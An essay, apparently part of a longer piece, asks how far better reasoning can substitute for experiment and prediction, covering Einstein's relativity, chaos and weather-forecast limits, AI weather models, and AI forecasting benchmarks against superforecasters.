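Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and titotal comes from not distinguishing between three stages of science. A scientist thinks of a hypothesis, ranks it by how probable it is given the existing evidence, and confirms it with an observation that rival hypotheses would have predicted wrongly.

Extra thought helps most with generating hypotheses. One of titotal's rival explanations, the accelerating spaceship, is very close to Einstein's starting idea that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. A mind that had thought of the spaceship and knew Riemann's geometry could plausibly go on to general relativity. So Yudkowsky's claim may well be true as written, but the apple would have contributed very little to the theory.

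Thought can also improve ranking if the mind has evidence it hasn't fully used. Yudkowsky's best example is Einstein. *Einstein's Speed* (2008) argues that Einstein studied the laws physicists already had and asked what kind of law would belong with them, rather than looking for a law to fit the motions of the planets. He had already removed absolute speed from physics and now wanted to remove absolute acceleration. He also knew that a body's weight is always exactly proportional to its inertia, its resistance to being pushed. This would follow if gravity were a kind of inertia. After several years of learning the mathematics, he wrote down the simplest equations with the properties he wanted. They explained why Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts.

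Einstein developed relativity by reasoning rather than experiment, but he relied on other people's measurements, which a mind with only a webcam would not have had. The laws of electricity and magnetism he studied were based on decades of experiments. By 1890 the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had also shown with a delicate balance that weight and inertia are proportional to within about one part in twenty million.

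Existing data on Mercury's orbit also helped Einstein correct his theory, whereas in Yudkowsky's account he made no mistake that needed further evidence to correct and used Mercury only to check his answer. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated the orbit from an earlier version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds instead of 43. In a November 1915 letter to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld, Einstein listed this failure among his reasons for abandoning that version.

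Yudkowsky also defends Einstein's confidence in general relativity before the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers tested its prediction of how the Sun bends starlight. He argues in *Einstein's Arrogance* that nobody could pick the right equations out of so many without already having strong evidence for them. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment that most theorists wrongly think they are right, so Einstein may have been lucky. Lord Kelvin, for instance, proposed in 1867 that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether, a substance that physicists then believed filled space. The idea was elegant, and able mathematicians worked on it for years, but it was wrong. Yudkowsky also warns that people remember the thinkers who reached the truth first and forget many others who tried to reach it by thought alone and failed.

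Confirming a theory requires observation as well as reasoning. Einstein had his final equations in November 1915, but he could not confirm by reasoning alone that stars near the eclipsed Sun would appear where the equations predicted. A more capable physicist might have found a test that didn't require an eclipse, but someone would still have had to build the equipment and take the reading.

### Starting from the scientific literature

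As titotal grants, no real AI would start from three frames. Current systems have read much of the scientific literature, including many accounts of general relativity. The best argument for powerful inference is that this literature may support many conclusions that nobody has drawn. At the end of Yudkowsky's story, the captive humans get hold of a few of the aliens' physics papers and learn "far more from their experiments than they had".

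Published data sometimes contains the evidence for a discovery years before anyone makes it. Mercury's odd orbit, one of the best pieces of evidence for general relativity, had been in the astronomical literature since 1859, 56 years before the theory explained it. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb in the cold, have unusually thick blood. No one had connected the two. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. No person can read more than a small fraction of what scientists publish, so a system that could read all of it and reason well would probably find many more such links. It is hard to say how many, since we can't count inferences that nobody has noticed.

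But the literature can support a wrong inference as readily as a right one. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier saw that Uranus was straying from its predicted path and calculated the position of an unknown planet that could be causing this. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. When he later found that Mercury was straying too, he proposed another unknown planet, closer to the Sun. Astronomers named it Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. Le Verrier had good data and reasoned in much the same way both times, and astronomers could find out which planet existed only by looking through telescopes.

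Thought can therefore replace some experiments, but not all. Suppose a billion theories are equally probable and each experiment has a yes-or-no result. A researcher whose experiments each rule out a quarter of the remaining theories needs about 72 experiments to find the right one. The best possible researcher rules out half each time and needs 30. A measurement with many possible results can rule out more at once, and existing papers may already contain some of the answers, so the real saving could be much larger. The remaining experiments depend on instruments and on events outside the researcher's control. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015, using lasers and mirrors that could register a change in length far smaller than a proton. A superintelligence might have designed that detector decades earlier, but it would still have had to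 get it built and wait for a wave to arrive.

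## How far ahead can a chaotic system be predicted?

Le Verrier could predict Neptune's position to within a degree because small errors in the measured positions of Uranus caused only small errors in his answer. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present state grow exponentially and soon ruin the forecast. Even a forecaster with the exact laws and unlimited computing power would have this problem, because nobody can measure the present perfectly.

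Suppose a forecast starts with an error δ₀ that grows at a rate λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After a time t, the error is δ₀ × e^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error its user can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

If errors double every day and a forecast is useful until its error reaches a thousand times the initial one, the forecast lasts about ten days. Instruments twice as accurate add one day. Instruments a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast to about 20 days, and instruments a million times as accurate extend it to about 30. Heninger and Johnson point out that the length of a useful forecast grows only logarithmically with measurement accuracy. They guess that this is why weather forecasts have improved at a steady pace while the computing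 power used for them grew exponentially.

A better mind can reduce the initial error by designing better instruments or by inferring more from their readings. It can also correct mistakes in its model of the system. But thinking harder does not change λ, the rate at which small errors grow, because λ is a property of the system.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In the same investigation, the research group AI Impacts calculated the prediction horizon for an idealised game of pinball. Three disks of radius R = 2 centimetres stand in a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 centimetres between them. The ball moves without friction, and the player tries to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

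Two launches differ only by a tiny sideways distance d. Because a disk is curved, the two balls hit it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions. For a nearly head-on hit, those directions differ by an angle of d/R. The bounce doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of 2d/R to each other. By the time they reach the next disk, they are 2L/R × d apart. With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so each nearly head-on bounce multiplies the error by five, and a glancing hit multiplies it by more.

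An atom is about 10^−10 metres across. Over 12 bounces, an error of that size grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one of two balls that started an atom's width apart could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Improving the aim a millionfold, to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces.

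AI Impacts argues that no intelligence could do better, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width without making its velocity less certain. This overstates the quantum limit for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle allows a precision of about 10^−17 metres, ten million times finer than an atom. Uneven surfaces and the vibration of warm atoms would limit a player's aim well before the quantum limit mattered. But even a player who reached the quantum limit would gain only about ten more bounces, so AI Impacts' conclusion barely depends on where the limit lies.

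### Lorenz's limit

According to the formula, a forecaster could predict any distance ahead by making the initial error small enough. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this may be impossible for the weather. *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) proposed that some fluids obey exact laws and yet are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems".

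The atmosphere moves on many scales at once, from gusts a few metres across to waves that circle the planet. Errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones, and they spread upwards into the larger motions. Suppose that observers measure all motions larger than 1,000 kilometres perfectly, and that errors in smaller motions take five days to spoil the forecast of the largest weather patterns. If observers also removed every error between 500 and 1,000 kilometres, the remaining errors would first have to spread up to 1,000 kilometres, which would add about 3.1 days. In the kind of turbulence that gives Lorenz's limit, each further halving of size adds only about 63% as much time as the one before, so the next two would add about 2 days and 1.25 days. Even infinitely many halvings would extend the forecast to only 13.5 days, including the original five.

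Meteorologists call this limit on prediction the butterfly effect, after a 1972 talk in which Lorenz asked whether a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Their claim is stronger than the popular idea that small causes have large effects, because it means that forecasts can't reach past a finite horizon, however good the measurements are.

The argument depends on how much energy the small motions carry. If they carry too little, the steps do not shrink and the horizon has no upper limit. In the atmosphere, energy falls steeply as motions get smaller, down to about 400 kilometres, and more gently below that, so a finite limit depends mainly on motions below that size. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that meteorologists widely accept Lorenz's theory but not the model behind it, which combines equations for two-dimensional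 flow with an energy distribution from a different kind of turbulence. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argued that interactions among many scales can make large-scale motion more predictable.

More realistic simulations support Lorenz. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran a physics-based model detailed enough to represent individual storms, with initial errors a thousandth the size of those in current forecasts. The energy of the differences between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. In such simulations, errors first disrupt the pattern of clouds, then spread outwards through waves in the air, and after about two weeks affect even planet-sized patterns.

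The two-week figure comes from models like these. The theory that guarantees an eventual loss of predictability doesn't give the rate of that loss (Lorenz 1975). The figure applies only to broad pressure patterns several kilometres up. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu 2024) gives one to two days for rain from storms and one to three days for the strength of a mature tropical cyclone.

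Current forecasts can still improve before they reach Lorenz's limit. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect takes over only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Until then, errors in the large patterns matter more. Durran and Gingrich (2014) reached a similar view after studying forecasts of two winter storms, in which the largest starting errors were at the longest wavelengths.

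### AI forecasts in 2026

The newest forecasting systems are AI models that learn from about 40 years of weather records instead of solving the equations of physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a leading forecaster, has used one alongside its physics-based model since 2025. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, note that AI models have beaten the best physics-based ones in forecasts up to ten days ahead and, once trained, run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. AI models are less reliable for extremes without precedent in the records.

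The success of neural networks at weather forecasting should make people cautious about declaring limits. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) recall in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that Lorenz and others doubted anyone could forecast well from past records alone. One estimate was that it would take 10^30 years of records, but this assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day closely resembling today and copy what happened next. Neural networks instead learn general rules, and can apply what they learn from storms in one region to another, so they aren't bound by that estimate.

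The forecast horizon has moved much less. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine leading AI models for a simulated year each. Such models forecast well up to about 15 days ahead, but over longer periods some become numerically unstable, some drift from a realistic climate, and others fail to reproduce the seasons.

### Thirty days, with hindsight

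Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind that forecasts the weather in six-hour steps. They started each forecast from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and compared it with the ERA5 data for the following days. They then calculated how each starting value affected the error, adjusted all the values slightly to reduce it, and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones.

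Vonich and Hakim did this for two starting times on every day of 2020, 732 in all. At ten days, the average squared error was 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, so the typical error was about 63% lower. The improvement in squared error was never less than 77%. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and optimised the conditions over 32 days. These forecasts were as accurate at 15 days as ordinary ones were at five. They remained useful by a standard measure for 27.5 days and had detectable skill until day 33. The changes to the starting conditions were no larger than the typical errors in such reconstructions.

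Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because Vonich and Hakim needed to know the weather for most of the 30 days to find the starting conditions for a 30-day forecast. Similarly, a pinball player with a film of a finished game could search for a launch that reproduces it in a simulation, but would be no better at predicting the next game. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting conditions exist.

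Even that claim depends on whether the researchers found more accurate starting conditions or ones that offset GraphCast's own errors. They tested this by giving the same conditions to Huawei's AI model, Pangu-Weather. At four days, the conditions reduced GraphCast's squared error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. Part of the gap may arise because Pangu-Weather uses only one of the two atmospheric snapshots that GraphCast starts from. But much of the improvement seems to be specific to GraphCast.

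A follow-up by the same researchers, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), strengthens this doubt. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 forecasts. Adding about 90,000 parameters, a quarter of a percent of the model's size, cut the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as correcting the starting conditions did. Adding only 1,536 cut it by 71%. The starting conditions and the model can't each be responsible for most of the same error, so a large improvement from adjusting either one doesn't show which was wrong.

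Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The changes that passed this test reduced GraphCast's typical error by 31% on their own, compared with 79% without the test. But they reduced Pangu-Weather's error by 21%, more than the 14% from the unrestricted changes. So some of the correction probably reflects errors in the recorded weather. But the researchers now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer natural limit, because they can't tell how much of the correction is real and how much is overfitting.

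### What AI weather models leave out

GraphCast may also be the wrong tool for finding the limit. If tiny errors grow too slowly in a model, the atmosphere will look more predictable than it is. Selz and Craig (2023) found in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that Pangu-Weather showed no butterfly effect. In their 2026 paper, they tested six AI models, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the effect in a physically realistic way. Tiny errors grew quickly in GraphCast, but as numerical noise across the map, whereas in the physics-based model they grew where it was raining. In two other models, the fast growth disappeared when the researchers switched to a different type of computer chip.

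Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in four newer models, including one from ECMWF, that produce a range of possible forecasts. Both groups chose the same starting day, 26 June 2021, for its strong storms over North America, so their results are less general than the number of models suggests.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested more starting dates and found a likely cause. They trained AI models on Lorenz's equations for a toy atmosphere, in which 8 slow variables represent large weather patterns and 256 fast ones represent small disturbances. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables, sampled at short intervals, showed something like it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Real weather records resemble the first case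 because they omit most small motions. An AI model trained on them can learn the average effect of thunderstorms on the larger pattern without reproducing the rapid growth of errors inside each storm.

The same trade-off appeared in versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with 1-hour steps made them for only 2 days, and tiny errors grew in it much as they do in physics-based models. This comparison is harder to interpret because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add error. It also produced small-scale variations larger than those in real weather.

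A model can therefore forecast well and still give the wrong ultimate limit on prediction. With today's errors in the starting measurements, the butterfly effect hardly matters, so leaving it out barely reduces accuracy and may even improve it. It would matter for forecasts that start from nearly perfect measurements, which a 30-day horizon would require.

Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the same model. If small errors always ruined the large patterns within two weeks, they argue, no starting conditions should have worked for a month. They think small disturbances may affect the large patterns only weakly. This argument is serious, but it is much weaker if the adjusted starting conditions also make up for GraphCast's mistakes. A much better test would be to make forecasts in advance, using only past data to find the starting conditions,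 but Vonich and Hakim don't yet have a method for doing this.

### What stays predictable

The long-run statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable even when its exact state is not. One such system repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Errors double at each step on average, so someone who knows the starting number to 15 decimal places can say almost nothing about its value 50 steps later. But from nearly any starting point, the values fall below 0.25 exactly a third of the time in the long run. Similarly, nobody can say in March whether it will rain in London on 14 July, but records show fairly well how often it rains there in July. An engineer can use that frequency to design a drain, but it isn't enough to pick a dry day for a wedding.

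Some weather patterns also change slowly enough to forecast beyond two weeks, partly because the ocean warms and cools slowly. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) trained an AI model to predict only these slow patterns. The model performed about as well as ECMWF's physics-based system, and did better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) trained an AI model on more than 10,000 years of simulated weather, and that model also roughly matched ECMWF's long-range forecasts. Both projects made progress by choosing to predict something that remains predictable despite chaos, and a more capable mind might find many more such things to predict.

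Even the long-run statistics of a chaotic system can be unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson describe chaotic systems that can settle into several patterns of behaviour depending on how they start, and others whose long-run averages change unpredictably. They accept that a superintelligence might find regularities in such systems that people have missed, but they don't think it could recover the information that chaos has destroyed.

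### Control instead of prediction

Good pinball players beat bad ones even though neither can predict the ball's path a dozen bounces ahead. AI Impacts explains that experts catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, then aim at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. This keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic.

An engineer could also control the chaotic part. Suppose a camera measures the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce, and magnets under the table can nudge the ball. By the next disk, the error grows to about half a millimetre, which a small push can correct. The magnets could keep the ball bouncing among the disks all day, though the system never predicts more than one bounce ahead. The 12-bounce limit applies only to a player who launches the ball and then leaves it alone.

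Engineers call this feedback control, and Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 that it can work with very small pushes. A chaotic system passes close to many regular, repeating motions but never stays on any of them. A controller can wait until the system comes near one of these motions, then keep it there with slight corrections. The prediction horizon only has to be longer than the time between corrections, so fast sensors can make up for a short one.

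Around 1950, John von Neumann hoped to control the weather in a similar way, with small disturbances at well-chosen points. Chaos would help by magnifying each disturbance. But to choose a small push today that moves a hurricane in two weeks, someone would have to predict the weather over those two weeks both with and without the push. Frequent corrections would avoid the need for such a long forecast, but they would require instruments throughout the atmosphere and machines that can move enough air before the errors grow too large for them to correct.

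## Does better reasoning make world events more predictable?

Meteorologists can estimate how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather because they have equations for how forecast errors grow. Nobody has such equations for elections, wars or interest rates, so researchers instead ask many people to forecast the same events, score their answers, and measure how much better the best forecasters do than the rest.

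The psychologist Philip Tetlock was the first to test expert forecasts on a large scale. Over about two decades, he collected probabilities from nearly 300 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they were poor forecasters and that the most confident pundits were the worst (Flahavan, *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*). On average, the experts did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

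Tetlock's result could mean either that politics is close to unpredictable or that pundits are bad at predicting it. Tournaments that the American intelligence research agency IARPA launched in 2011 favoured the second explanation. Thousands of volunteers answered geopolitical questions, and a small group, whom Tetlock's team called superforecasters, stayed among the most accurate year after year. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times. Both groups could read the same news, but superforecasters also worked in teams and revised their forecasts more often, so the fivefold gain didn't come from better reasoning alone.

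Later work on the same kind of tournament suggests that the choice of forecasters matters a great deal. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that crowds of elite forecasters were much more accurate than crowds three times as large made up of good but less skilled forecasters. This held both in prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and in polls that asked for probabilities. The method of combining forecasts matters too. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, 2017) describes an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the polls, but polls of teams were more accurate than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and better forecasters, and corrected for over- or underconfidence.

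### Scoring a forecast

Most of these tournaments used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave (p) and the outcome (o), where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecaster who puts an 80% chance on a ceasefire holding until June scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it holds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

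Suppose ten ceasefires look equally promising and eight hold. Our forecaster, who gave each an 80% chance, averages (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. She would have scored 0.20 by saying 100% each time and 0.17 by saying 70%. If nothing anyone could have found out distinguished the eight ceasefires from the two, 0.16 was the best possible score, even for a superintelligence. But perhaps two of the armies were secretly buying shells, and a sharper reader of shipping records would have noticed. In that case, a score closer to a perfect zero was possible. We can't tell from her score which case is true, and much of the dispute about AI forecasting is over this question.

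### A prediction about AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They think such events have high irreducible uncertainty, and that people already forecast them almost as well as that uncertainty allows. They consider chess different because machines win at it through speed, and speed matters that much in few real tasks.

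Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction is not fully precise. Human forecasters have small, well-known faults, such as poor calibration. For example, events they give an 80% chance often happen more or less than 80% of the time. A machine could gain a little just by avoiding such faults, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't specify how large a gain would count against their prediction.

By 2026, some researchers were claiming that language models matched superforecasters. Most of these claims relied on backtesting, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review written for the forecasting website Metaculus, casts doubt on these results because information about the outcome can leak in, for example through a news article that a search engine has misdated. The model may also have learned the outcome in training, and can't easily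 ignore it.

### ForecastBench

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that ForecastBench avoids the leak by using only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from regularly published figures such as share prices and deaths in armed conflicts. The other half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

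The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published its latest results in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the start-up Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for news on each, and combines the forecasts of several language models. The institute tested whether this system was as accurate as the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in that direction, 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. AI systems had already caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi was now the first AI developer to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

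A test with too few questions can produce high p-values even when one side is better, so they don't prove that AI and the superforecasters are equal. The institute calls its results more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It also warns that its estimate of the superforecasters' performance gets less reliable with time. They last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, on different questions from those the AI systems now answer, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the new ones.

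*Not So Fast* is a reply from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's team and now sells superforecasters' services. Good Judgment objects that AI developers keep improving their systems while the human score has not been updated since July 2024. It also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research from the original tournaments showed that teams do better than individuals. And it thinks that many market questions are too easy to answer from a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, whereas its clients ask about new situations with little data. An earlier piece, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

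A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that it compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. This puts the model at a disadvantage, because a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. This matters less for Cassi's system, which is a small group of models.

The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. New human forecasts would remove the most serious objection, though Good Judgment thinks that forecasts from a single round would also become outdated in time.

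### Are the machines copying market prices?

For each market question, ForecastBench supplies the market's price, which is close to the probability traders give the event. A system could do well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how many forecasters beat the market. ForecastBench takes each forecaster's Brier score on a market question and subtracts the market's score, so anyone who matches the market gets zero. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because among hundreds of entries a few will look good by luck.

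Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On the 57 resolved market questions from their round, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. Cassi's system beat the market by a slightly larger margin on its own set of questions. Each result would be statistically significant if it were the only one tested. Dominus thinks it is fair to judge each on its own, because other people had singled out these two before he began.

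His test was also a little harder than it looks, because he compared forecasters with the market price on the day their forecasts were due, while the price given in the question was ten days older and somewhat less accurate. By his count, about a quarter of the entries on the public leaderboard scored higher than they would have by submitting the older price.

The institute's own simple models provide the clearest evidence on copying, because they answered the same questions with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71. So these models had almost no forecasting skill of their own on market questions, and their changes to the price made their forecasts less accurate.

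That is weak evidence about the best systems. A skilled forecaster will agree with a good price most of the time, so a close match doesn't prove copying, and Cassi's system seems to have added something beyond the price. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mention them in their written reasons.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one correct call at 100% is weak evidence of better judgement. A 92% forecast would have scored only 0.006 worse on the Brier score, whereas a wrong forecast of 100% would have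 scored 1, the worst score possible.

### Live contests with people

Metaculus runs a contest that meets two of Good Judgment's objections. Each season, Pro Forecasters chosen for their records on the site answer new questions. They can see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots can't see them. *FutureEval Spring Results* compares a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions from early 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The organisers chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so that no bot could join the team through luck on these 99.

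For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability the Pros gave it. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, about what they would score by giving 49% to every outcome the Pros gave 60%. By spring 2026 their average was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the next season, equivalent to giving 59.8% where the Pros gave 60%.

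The Pros still did better as individuals. In the summer season, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Combining forecasts probably helped the bots more than the Pros, but it works only with good bots; a team of all 274 scored −12.

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, described the results and reported that forecasters on the site gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. On 5 September a bot won it, and other bots came second and fifth. The winning bot's maker, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million in total, which suggests that most of the bots' skill comes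 from language models that anyone can rent.

A cup is a weaker test than the Pro contest. It has only about 50 questions, so luck strongly affects the top rankings, and its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

These results so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which allowed for AI that equals trained humans. But the bots went from far behind to level in about a year, and none of these contests has yet shown them slowing down. Alexander calls the prediction a great test case and expects a decisive answer within two years. The result may be harder to interpret than he thinks. If the bots stop near the human level, it could be because people already forecast about as well as possible, or because the bots rely on human prices and commentary and have no better source to learn from. A clear lead over the Pros would be easier to interpret, since a shortage of good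 material could not explain it.

### How much room is left?

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction markets with much simpler methods on thousands of sports matches and film openings. Markets were expected to do well because they gather information from everyone who bets. For American professional football, the Las Vegas betting market was only 3% more accurate than a statistical model with three parameters, and 1% more accurate than a poll of fans. For film takings, the market's advantage over a simple model was about 6%. The researchers concluded that returns to information diminish very steeply in these fields. Two or three facts, such as which team is at home and how often each has won lately, supply almost all the predictive power.

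Daniel Reeves, one of the researchers, has since used this result to argue that AI forecasters will level off near the best humans. Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* (2026) that there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans.

He first argues that sport is a bad guide because its organisers work hard to make it unpredictable. Nobody would watch "heightball", a game in which the players line up and the tallest wins. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams even, so any method of predicting results will do only slightly better than chance.

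Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated their analysis on games between a winning team and a losing one. The simple model was typically off by 13.5 points and the two betting markets by 13.0 and 13.2, so the markets' advantage stayed small even when the teams were uneven. Alexander is unconvinced, because geopolitical forecasts improve on guessing by more than football forecasts do. The markets' Brier score on football was about 0.04 better than that of someone who always says 50%, while the Pros' score on Metaculus questions is 0.13 better.

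World events are more predictable than football, as Alexander says, but this doesn't tell us how much predictability people have missed. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the Pros must score about 0.12. Some of that 0.12 comes from irreducible uncertainty and better forecasting could remove the rest, but nobody knows how to separate the two.

Alexander tries to estimate from past improvements how much better forecasting could get. He uses a scale on which the language model GPT-4 scores 0, professional superforecasters score 35, and a perfect forecaster would score about 100. He then estimates what the best possible AI would score if its advantage over people were as large as some other advantage we can measure. To make the scores easier to grasp, he imagines an event that will happen but has a market probability of 50%, and calculates the probability the AI would give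 it on average.

| Size of the AI's advantage | Score | Average forecast for an event that happens |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple models, from Goel and colleagues | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs over the best players, judged by handicaps | 85 | 62% |

A move from 50% to 54% is an average of larger changes in both directions. Imagine an AI that looks at many events the market puts at 50%, gives 64% to half of them and 36% to the others, and is right about those chances. Of the events that happen, 64% will be ones it put at 64%, and 36% will be ones it put at 36%. Its average forecast for them is therefore 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or 54%. A trader with this AI could pay 50 cents for bets worth 64 cents, a profit of 28% on average before fees. To reach the highest estimate, 62%, the AI would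 have to forecast about 75% and 25%. Even then, its Brier score on these events would be 0.19, against 0.25 for the market, so three-quarters of the market's error would remain.

These estimates are very rough, as Alexander says. He guessed several points on his scale or worked them out quickly with help from AI. The figure for Samotsvety comes from the team's own account of its record, and one reviewer thought its true score was nearer 40 than 50. More importantly, none of the three comparisons measures the irreducible uncertainty in world events. We can't infer from the size of one past improvement how many more are possible, and chess, unlike world events, has no hidden information or outside shocks. Alexander accepts that the true figure could be "totally different" if AI turns out much better or worse than past technologies.

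Betting profits give some independent evidence that market prices could be more accurate. A developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a large prediction market, and another firm's portfolio there rose by 6% in about three months. Such stories overstate the room for improvement, since traders who lose money rarely tell reporters. A bot can also profit by checking hundreds of markets that no careful person has had time to look at. Preseen's developer told Alexander that he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

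Making forecasts cheaper could matter more than making them slightly better. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the firm FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Even if AI never became more accurate than people, charities and town councils that could never have hired a team of forecasters could get a good forecast before every large decision, though they might not act on it.

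### Long-range, conditional and causal questions

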